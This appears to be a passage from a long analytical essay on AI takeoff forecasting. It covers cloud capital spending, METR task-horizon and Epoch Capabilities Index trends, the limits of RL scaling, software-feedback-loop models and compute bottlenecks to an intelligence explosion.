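Expectations must account for some of the spending, since Amazon's has grown much faster than its cloud revenue. Investors who value future automation as *GATE*'s planner does can rationally fund years of losses. Spending based on such expectations is weak evidence of current returns to compute, and it could fall quickly if investors lost confidence. The big cloud companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, although Alphabet had the largest fall, which also reflected slower growth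 in its search business.

Contracts delay any such fall in spending. By the end of September 2026 Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. Spending could therefore stay high for some time after executives change their minds, and new commitments for 2028 and 2029 would be a better sign of what they expect than current spending. Oracle has already said that its capital spending will peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, when it expects to pay for growth without outside money.

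## Task-horizon and capability-index trends since 2024

Spending continued through the pretraining slowdown, and measured progress sped up. METR's task horizon, the length of task that an AI can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, both cover the whole period from GPT-4 to late 2026. Both have risen faster since early 2024 than before. A takeoff model based on pretraining has to account for what offset the slowdown and whether that source of progress will last.

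### How METR and Epoch AI measure progress

METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. The average time of those who succeed becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, the probability of success is

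P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code would finish sooner.

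Epoch AI's index combines 37 benchmarks, according to Benjamin Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so models don't need to be tested on every benchmark, and harder benchmarks can be added as models master the old ones. The scale is arbitrary, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130. Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that AI will suddenly take off, cites Epoch AI's rule of thumb that a five-point gain on the index corresponds to about one doubling of the task horizon.

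### Both series since GPT-4

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 142 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | about 161 |
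| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |

Most of these horizons come from a revision that METR (2026) published in January, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The horizons for o1 and Opus 4.6 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The index value for Mythos Preview is an outside estimate, converted from Anthropic's version of the index, and is probably slightly too high.

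METR's January revision gives these doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks (days) | Doubling time, new tasks (days) | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| since 2023 | 165 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| since 2024 | 109 | 89 | 17-fold |

Scores on the index began rising faster at about the same time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. By the five-point rule, the doubling time fell from roughly seven and a half months to four, close to METR's figures. A later Epoch AI estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's version of the index.

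The doubling times depend on METR's choice of tasks and how it fits the curve. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps the fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%. Even a 20% cut to Opus 4.5's horizon would lengthen the average doubling time since GPT-4 by only about 5%.

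LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since an error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make those tasks seem shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

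METR's curve also assumes that difficulty for AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) allowed a nonlinear relation and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, then get harder at a steady rate. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed most of the easy stretch during 2024, when the trend appears to speed up, so part of that acceleration may be an artefact. It cannot all be one, because the horizon doubled about every 113 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, both well above 30 minutes, compared with about every 200 days in the older trend.

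### When METR's tasks became too short

METR needs a model to complete some tasks and fail others to estimate its time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed too few, so METR's estimate of 12 hours had a confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

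In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, expected the best task horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. In May, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart with a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

Mythos Preview looked like a break in the trend on Anthropic's version of the index, which probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's, with about six months of progress in two. Anthropic estimated that growth became 1.9 times faster if the break came at Opus 4.5 and 4.3 times faster if it came at Opus 4.6. Todd expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% horizon of about six hours, which METR could still measure. But METR's figure, according to Naam, was three hours, about three times the horizon of Opus 4.6 at the same success rate.

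METR extended its tests in November 2026. The new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

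### What RL and inference bought

Ord attributes continued progress to developers putting compute into RL and longer thinking after pretraining stalled. He estimates that longer thinking produced most of the first gain over base models. RL made answers of the same length somewhat better, but in the example he examined, it contributed much more by teaching the model to use chains of reasoning about 30 times longer.

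His reading of OpenAI's o1 charts implied that ten times as much RL compute improves scores about as much as three times as much thinking. A later OpenAI chart supports this rate: over the training of o1 and o3, RL compute rose 10,000-fold while the score on a version of the AIME mathematics test rose from about 26% to 88%. On programming and science benchmarks, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same score. That fits the rule if OpenAI used ten times as much RL compute to train GPT-5 as o3, which the company has not confirmed.

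Ord combines this rate with estimates that 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more pretraining, roughly the step between whole-numbered GPT generations up to GPT-4. RL compute would then have to grow a millionfold to match one such step. He attributes this inefficiency to how little a model learns from each attempt. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while RL may give it one signal of success or failure after thousands of tokens. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

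These conversion rates come from a few benchmarks, most of them mathematical, and are also subject to Epoch AI's objection that OpenAI removed the numbers from the o1 charts. If the rates are roughly right, spending more on RL was worthwhile only because developers started with so little of it.

### A boost that can happen only once

Suppose a developer spends 1 unit of compute on pretraining and starts with 0.01 units of RL. By Ord's rule, each tenfold increase in RL brings the same gain in ability, but its cost changes greatly:

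| RL compute | Total training compute | Rise in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord's illustration puts o1 in the first row and o3 in the second. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggests that Grok 4 had reached the third, where RL costs as much as pretraining. In October 2025, Ord thought the other leading developers were not far behind. He estimated that RL compute had by then grown about a millionfold, which had at most doubled the total cost of training. Another millionfold increase would multiply the total cost by about a million.

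This suggests that the fast pace of 2024 and 2025 was temporary. RL can catch up with pretraining only once, and after that, horizons would go back to doubling about every seven months, perhaps in 2026 or 2027. The extra progress would remain. Two years of doubling every three and a half months instead of every seven leaves horizons about 11 times longer than they would otherwise have been, equal to two extra years of progress at the old rate. Extrapolating from 2024 and 2025 in a takeoff model would wrongly treat this one-time gain as a permanent rate of growth.

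No slowdown had appeared by November 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 index points more than GPT-5 after 13 months, or about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend since 2024. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's November study of Anthropic found index growth 1.9 times faster since October 2025, and that METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute as the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results for public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at the old rate, but that Anthropic's unreleased models do not fit this pattern.

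These results count against the forecast but do not refute the argument about RL. The forecast depended on nothing replacing RL as a source of gains that take little compute, and the larger pretraining runs of 2026 may have replaced it. In that case, gains from RL could have started to require much more compute when predicted, while the overall trend stayed steady. Developers could settle the question by publishing how they divide training compute between pretraining and RL.

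### Better software and data

Improvements in algorithms and data could also explain the faster pace, and they have no obvious stopping point. The timing gives this explanation some support, because Epoch AI estimates that the faster trend began in early 2024, months before OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in September. But that estimate is based on so few models that it could easily be several months off.

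Growth in training compute explains less, since by Ord's estimate it slowed while horizons lengthened faster than before. GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, yet its horizon was about 60 times as long as GPT-4's. Horizons therefore grew more per unit of training compute. On this evidence alone, the improvement could have come from better pretraining algorithms, early RL gains that took little compute, or longer thinking when METR ran the tests.

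Progress has been smooth, which suggests that several improvements contributed. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls thinking early that year that greatly scaled-up RL might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 reached 2.3 hours on the scale METR used then. Greenblatt estimates that the horizon doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. There was no very large jump, despite much more RL.

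Mythos Preview is a partial exception. It cost users about five times more than its predecessor, so Todd infers that it was about five times larger. He considers chance and an unusually large increase in training compute the two most likely reasons for its lead. Anthropic could not keep up such increases for long, so the part of the gain due to compute might also be temporary.

### Tasks that are easy to check

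METR scored its original tasks automatically, so they had to be easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks of that kind. If developers train models on work that resembles the tests, measured ability will grow faster than general ability. Epoch AI's index is little help in detecting this, since most benchmarks also have answers that are easy to check.

METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks out of 16. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that the average was 3.2 and that no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. METR later found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program scored it. In the November tests, METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at grading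 philosophical arguments.

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show how wide the difference can be. Naam reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. Extrapolating from the capability index would give GPT-5.6 Sol an 80% horizon of about four hours, 16 times as long. Some of this gap is expected because the two sets of tasks differ. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* added in November that OpenAI's internal horizon had grown far more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predicted.

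At lower success rates, progress on the same kind of work looks faster. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents in October therefore did better than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, which means that the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with METR's trend, though OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. Success also varied widely between kinds of task, with 79% at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for running models.

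The bias towards checkable tasks explains why the published horizons overstate what AI can do in practice. Whether it also explains the acceleration is less clear. METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, with shorter or longer horizons, but its tests of judgement are too new to show a trend.

### From task length to takeoff speed

A steady exponential in task length is good evidence that flatter pretraining returns did not slow AI progress as a whole. It does not determine the length of takeoff, which depends on how far apart the easiest and hardest tasks are. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks when its horizon on METR's tests reaches H₂₀, and all of them when it reaches H₁₀₀. If the horizon doubles every d months, then

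takeoff = d × log₂(H₁₀₀ / H₂₀)

| H₁₀₀ / H₂₀ | Takeoff if horizons double every 4 months | Takeoff if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 year | 1.8 years |
| 100 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 10,000 | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

Nobody has measured this ratio, which plays the same role here as the effective-compute gap in Davidson's model. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude at any one time, which supports the lower rows of the table. In the table, a return to the old doubling time makes takeoff 75% longer at every ratio.

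Todd notes that many people expect the trend to bend upwards, because an AI that has learned to plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. One of his readers objected that junior programmers who can complete features over a few weeks are not necessarily ready to run projects that last for years. Fithian's results give a smaller reason for caution, because even for tasks that take humans less than 30 minutes, equal multiples of human time did not mean equal increases in difficulty.

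The trend is also weak evidence of what would happen if its inputs stopped growing. From 2023 to 2026, developers kept adding chips and researchers, and AI took on more of the research. Progress at a constant rate could mean that AI's help had begun to make up for ideas becoming harder to find, or that spending had grown fast enough to do so. Because the supply of chips grew rapidly in those years, the trend cannot test the software-only models, which hold that supply fixed.

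## The software feedback loop and its threshold

In software-only models, the AI workforce can grow only when better software lets the same chips do more. Progress accelerates if that workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

### Where the threshold comes from

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in the whole economy. If A is software efficiency and L is the amount of research labour, A improves at the rate

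dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here, δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The exponent λ sets how much a larger workforce helps. Jones took it to be at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β sets how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

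If the number of researchers stays constant, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, so progress keeps slowing. Jones suggested that technology grew exponentially in the past because the population did too.

Once AI does all the research, L is the compute devoted to research, C, multiplied by the number of AI researchers that each unit of compute can run. That number rises in proportion to A, so L = C × A and

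growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ. The doubling also makes further progress 2^β times harder. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1.

Each doubling of A also doubles the AI workforce, but research labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to keep the growth rate constant. If r is 1.39, labour has to grow 1.65-fold, so the doubling speeds up progress. If r is 0.8, labour has to grow 2.4-fold, so progress slows.

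Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. Both versions equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but their values can differ elsewhere. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, the ratio λ/β is 1.4 and Ord's r is 1.2.

### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued from past progress that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson's earlier takeoff model used an r of 1.25 for software. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made similar estimates for three fields and described how weak the data are.

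They compared the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency in each field with that of published papers, which they used as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend below 1, so progress might fade in those two fields.

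Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from elsewhere. For example, language models rely on residual connections, a technique for training deep networks that drew heavily on work in computer vision. To avoid this problem, Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's compute grew at a continuous rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. With compute weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, total research input grew at about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew at about 1.1, which puts r at roughly 0.96, just below the threshold.

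This estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI also built on academic research, whose budgets and staff grew more slowly than its own. Counting academic work would lower the growth of inputs and raise r. But all of these estimates would fall if a shortage of compute for experiments held research back. Algorithms that help only in large training runs also inflate estimates of r, although Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the effect is small.

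A bigger problem is that the models have to extrapolate far beyond the data. Economists have tested Jones's equation on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas in a software intelligence explosion the research workforce would grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost instant progress if the workforce is large enough. Ho and Whitfill object that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not finish the research in five minutes, since experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the effect of extra research depends on how good the software already is. This version avoids predicting almost instant progress but is harder to estimate.

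Even an accurate estimate of r would describe only the range of progress that researchers had measured. Ord points out that whether growth runs away depends on the whole relation between software quality and its rate of improvement, including at levels of quality nobody has reached. An r above 1 today is some evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is some evidence against it, but r could rise or fall later. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 because software will run into computational and physical limits.

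Estimates of where those limits lie are little more than guesses. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) relied partly on interviews about how far AI software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. One of them accepted, in reply to a critic, that the uncertainty was much wider than their simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

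### How quickly the loop would speed up

The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. Chan and colleagues average the results for the three fields and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software efficiency therefore makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They start from an estimate that better software now doubles training efficiency about every 4.5 months. After eight or nine more doublings, which take about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

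The average λ of 1.40 is above the maximum of 1 in Jones's theory. Taken literally, it implies that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much, which is hard to reconcile with the duplication that λ is meant to capture. The ratio of the two exponents, r, may still be about right. If both exponents were half as large, r would be the same, but each doubling would speed up progress by only 14%, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 32 months instead of 17.

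Chan and colleagues also assume that progress starts at today's pace, but a company that replaced several thousand researchers with millions of AI workers might speed up on the first day. If the doubling time is instead nine months, the faster end of the range used in *GATE*, both figures double.

### More copies and smarter copies

In the model described so far, better software only increases the number of AI researchers. Ord therefore calls this kind of growth a "labour explosion" and says that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. Better software also lets a developer train a more capable model with the same chips. The gain in capability depends on the returns to effective compute, so it is smaller if pretraining has diminishing returns.

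The two effects can be combined. Suppose each doubling of A doubles the number of copies, and also makes each copy better, by an amount worth another d doublings of labour. The workforce then grows by 1 + d doublings each time, and progress accelerates if

r × (1 + d) > 1

For example, an r of 0.8 is too low for acceleration if the only gain is more copies. If d is 0.5, the product r(1 + d) is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If flatter returns reduce d to 0.1, the product is 0.88 and progress slows down.

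If d is 0.5, ten times more effective training compute makes each AI researcher worth about three of the previous generation. If d is 0.1, the same increase makes each one worth only 1.26. The table below gives the r needed for acceleration at several values of d. Its last column repeats Chan and colleagues' calculation with their averages for λ and β and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| d | Worth of each AI researcher after 10 times more effective training compute | r needed for acceleration | Months until progress is ten times faster |
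|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.91 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 8 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 6 |

If flatter pretraining lowers d from 0.5 to 0.1, it changes whether progress accelerates only when r is between 0.67 and 0.91. Above that range, progress accelerates either way, but on these numbers it takes about five months longer to become ten times faster with the lower d. Below the range, progress slows either way. The estimate of r based on OpenAI's inputs, 0.96, is just above the range, and the central estimates from papers are well above it.

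The formula assumes that running efficiency doubles whenever training efficiency does. If developers only found ways to train better models, and running them took as much compute as before, the condition would be r × d > 1. With r at 1.39, d would have to be above 0.72, and a modest flattening could be enough to stop the loop. The faster running efficiency improves, the less a software explosion depends on pretraining.

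There is little evidence on d. Ho and Whitfill say there is very little data on whether an AI that is twice as smart is as useful as two AIs. They argue that the returns to intelligence in research could be extremely high, since an unlimited number of copies of GPT-2 would achieve almost nothing. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a crowd of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If these arguments are right, d could exceed 1. It could also rise as pretraining flattens if, as Pachocki predicts, each small reduction in loss near the floor brings a larger gain in ability.

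There are also reasons to expect a low d. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might not make current systems good at work whose quality no program can check. AI research includes both checkable and uncheckable work, so extra training could keep improving an AI's code while doing little for its choice of research questions.

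Past estimates of r would not reveal a fall in d, because they usually measure training efficiency, which can keep improving while the frontier moves more slowly. Someone who saw only the efficiency figures would expect the feedback loop to be as strong as before.

### Milestones in AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario models takeoff without an explicit r. According to a reader's comment on the newsletter Interconnects, its argument starts with a "superhuman coder", an AI that can fully automate research engineering, and proceeds to a "superhuman AI researcher", which can automate all of AI research. The forecast estimates how many years human researchers would need to get from the first to the second without AI's help, which the commenter puts at perhaps five.

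Dividing those human years by the speed-up from AI gives the length of the stage. If AI made research five times as fast as human work at the start of the stage and 25 times as fast at the end, with the speed-up rising by a constant percentage for each unit of progress, five human years of research would take about six months. These multipliers are illustrative, but they show how an estimate of years of human work can imply a takeoff of months.

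In this approach, diminishing returns to pretraining should raise the estimate of human years needed for the stage, because researchers have to find more of the improvement elsewhere. If the estimate were ten human years instead of five, the stage would last a year at the same speeds. Unlike Jones's equation, the calculation has no threshold below which progress fades. A forecaster who is too optimistic about pretraining will therefore predict too early a date, but will not wrongly predict a runaway process.

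The commenter, who thinks a rapid explosion is likely, calls AI 2027 "quite aggressive, but plausible". Estimates of the stage's length rest on judgement about research nobody has done yet, and no benchmark can check them in advance.

### Training each new generation

In Jones's equation, every improvement increases the workforce immediately. This fairly describes a better prompt or more efficient code for running a model, which a company can use the same day. A better pretraining method, however, helps only after someone has trained a model with it. Training a leading model takes about three months, according to Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which describes its methods as rough.

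The note starts from a guess that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled, with a plausible range from two to more than ten. Five doublings correspond to a difference of 0.2 between λ and β, about half the figure that Chan and colleagues use. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve training time. They can do this by using one doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better model in the same time. The pace of AI progress then doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration is about 20% slower but does not stop.

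Training time matters more if the loop is very strong. If one doubling of software efficiency would otherwise be enough to double the pace of research, the need to shorten training would raise the requirement to two doublings.

Forethought also simulated the loop in a spreadsheet. The simulation starts when a developer has just used 10²⁹ FLOP to train an AI that can do all AI research. The developer then puts half its compute into research and half into further training, and software efficiency at first doubles roughly once a month, about ten times as fast as today. The table gives the time until capability becomes infinite in the model, though a real system would reach some limit before then.

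| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | Months without training | Months with training, first run 100 days | Months with training, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the first run takes 100 days, training makes the explosion about three times longer, compared with 20% longer in the simpler calculation. The results differ because the simpler calculation assumes that automation arrives gradually and developers shorten their training runs as research speeds up, whereas the spreadsheet assumes that research suddenly becomes ten times faster when runs still take 100 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely unless developers have already cut training to a month or less, or can gain a lot from improvements that need no new pretraining run.

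The spreadsheet lets the developer build on earlier training, so it does not fully account for the need to start again. It also sets AI researchers' productivity proportional to the effective compute used to train them (d = 1 in the notation above), with no separate gain from running more copies. If pretraining returns have flattened, the times in the table are too short, and if returns are weak enough, the explosion would not happen at all.

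With flatter returns, however, a developer would lose less ability by using a doubling of effective compute to shorten a training run. The shift towards post-training also saves time, since a developer can improve one base model many times without pretraining a new one. Chan and colleagues list repeated post-training as a possible way around long runs, but say it is unclear how far it can go. A developer who relied on it would have faster cycles but gain less from each.

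### Generation time

Ord's paper centres its mathematics on the delay, the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. He calls this the generation time, a term from the study of populations and epidemics, and models capability as rising in steps instead of continuously.

When r is above 1, the curve from Jones's equation goes to infinity at a definite date. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 4.5/(1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. Ord does not think anyone in the field expects this literally. The model cannot describe what happens at that date, and some limit must take over before it.

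With steps, such a vertical asymptote becomes much harder to reach. Ord proves that it happens only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- The improvements from all the generations add up to an unlimited total.

In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time never exceeds four years while speed keeps doubling, so speed has a vertical asymptote at four years. If the generations instead lasted 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... years, the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no asymptote, however much each generation improved on the last.

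A generation time that stops shrinking has the same effect, because only a finite number of generations can then fit before any given date, and each one adds a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential. In a continuous model, an AI that improves at a rate proportional to the square of its ability reaches infinite ability on a fixed date. In a model with steps of equal length, its ability grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is finite at every date.

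For this reason, an accelerating trend need not lead to an asymptote. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, a modeller who used Jones's equation might infer a date when it would become infinite. In Ord's analysis, the measure would remain finite at every date if this pattern continued.

An explosion requires improvements that add up without limit, and flatter pretraining affects whether they do. If each gain is 25% smaller than the last, the total never exceeds four times the first gain, as with the compute gap, so there would be no explosion even if each generation took no time. If the gains are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, they eventually shrink more slowly and the total has no limit, although it takes 100 generations to reach about five times the first gain. The two patterns look alike for the first few generations, and nobody could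 measure more than those in time to act.

Some feedback loops in AI development take much longer than others. Designing the successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing better pretraining takes months. Rewriting the software that controls a model's tools and instructions can take seconds. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the model stays the same, and thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He proposes that governments consider requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially in pretraining and in RL on tasks with checkable answers.

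If each generation improves ability by a constant factor and there is a minimum generation time, an explosion happens in phases. Progress is exponential at first, at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the work and generations get shorter, growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation time reaches its minimum, growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate, and it levels off only when the software approaches its limits.

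The middle phase can greatly speed up progress. Suppose the first generation takes 100 days, each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of 30 days, and every generation doubles the AI's ability. At the initial pace, ability grows about 12-fold a year. After 12 generations, which take just under two years, growth levels off at more than 4,000-fold a year. If flatter pretraining returns cut the gain per generation from 100% to 25%, growth on the same schedule levels off at about 15-fold a year.

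Either outcome would be a fast takeoff compared with Davidson's three-year median. Ord gives a simpler case in which AI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up never grows, so a decade of progress at human speed would take one year.

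## Compute and data as limits on software progress

The equations behind the software feedback loop include only research labour. AI researchers also need chips to run experiments and data to train models. In a software-only explosion, the supply of chips hardly grows, and the supply of good human-made data may not grow much either. If either limits research, millions of AI workers could achieve less than the equations predict.

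### Research labour and experiment compute

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, each measured relative to its present level. If the two have equal weight, research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F then replaces L in Jones's equation. ρ measures how easily one input can substitute for the other. The more common measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is below 1 and K stays fixed, research effort can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its present level.

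| σ | ρ | Research effort with 1,000 times more labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, and argued that a similar value in AI research would end a software-only explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

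Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives several reasons to expect labour to substitute for compute more easily in AI research than the manufacturing studies suggest. Those studies observe roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Firms also reorganise around whatever is plentiful, so estimates of substitutability over longer periods are higher. Finally, Davidson finds the implied ceilings on the speed of progress implausible. Unlimited researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop failures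 early, and he doubts the speed-up would be less than tenfold.

Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that compute would do little to slow the early stages of an explosion. In the table, though, a thousandfold increase in labour yields a third as much research effort at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise by five orders of magnitude in a year without more hardware.

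Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case implies for the feedback loop. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the models without compute. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for r depends on labour's share of the work. With a half share, r must be above 2, higher than Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9. If σ is below 1, progress accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then also produce an explosion.

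Better algorithms may relax these conditions. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on equally capable models. If the number of experiments is what matters, both inputs grow with software efficiency, and the requirement for r falls back to 1.

### What four laboratories bought

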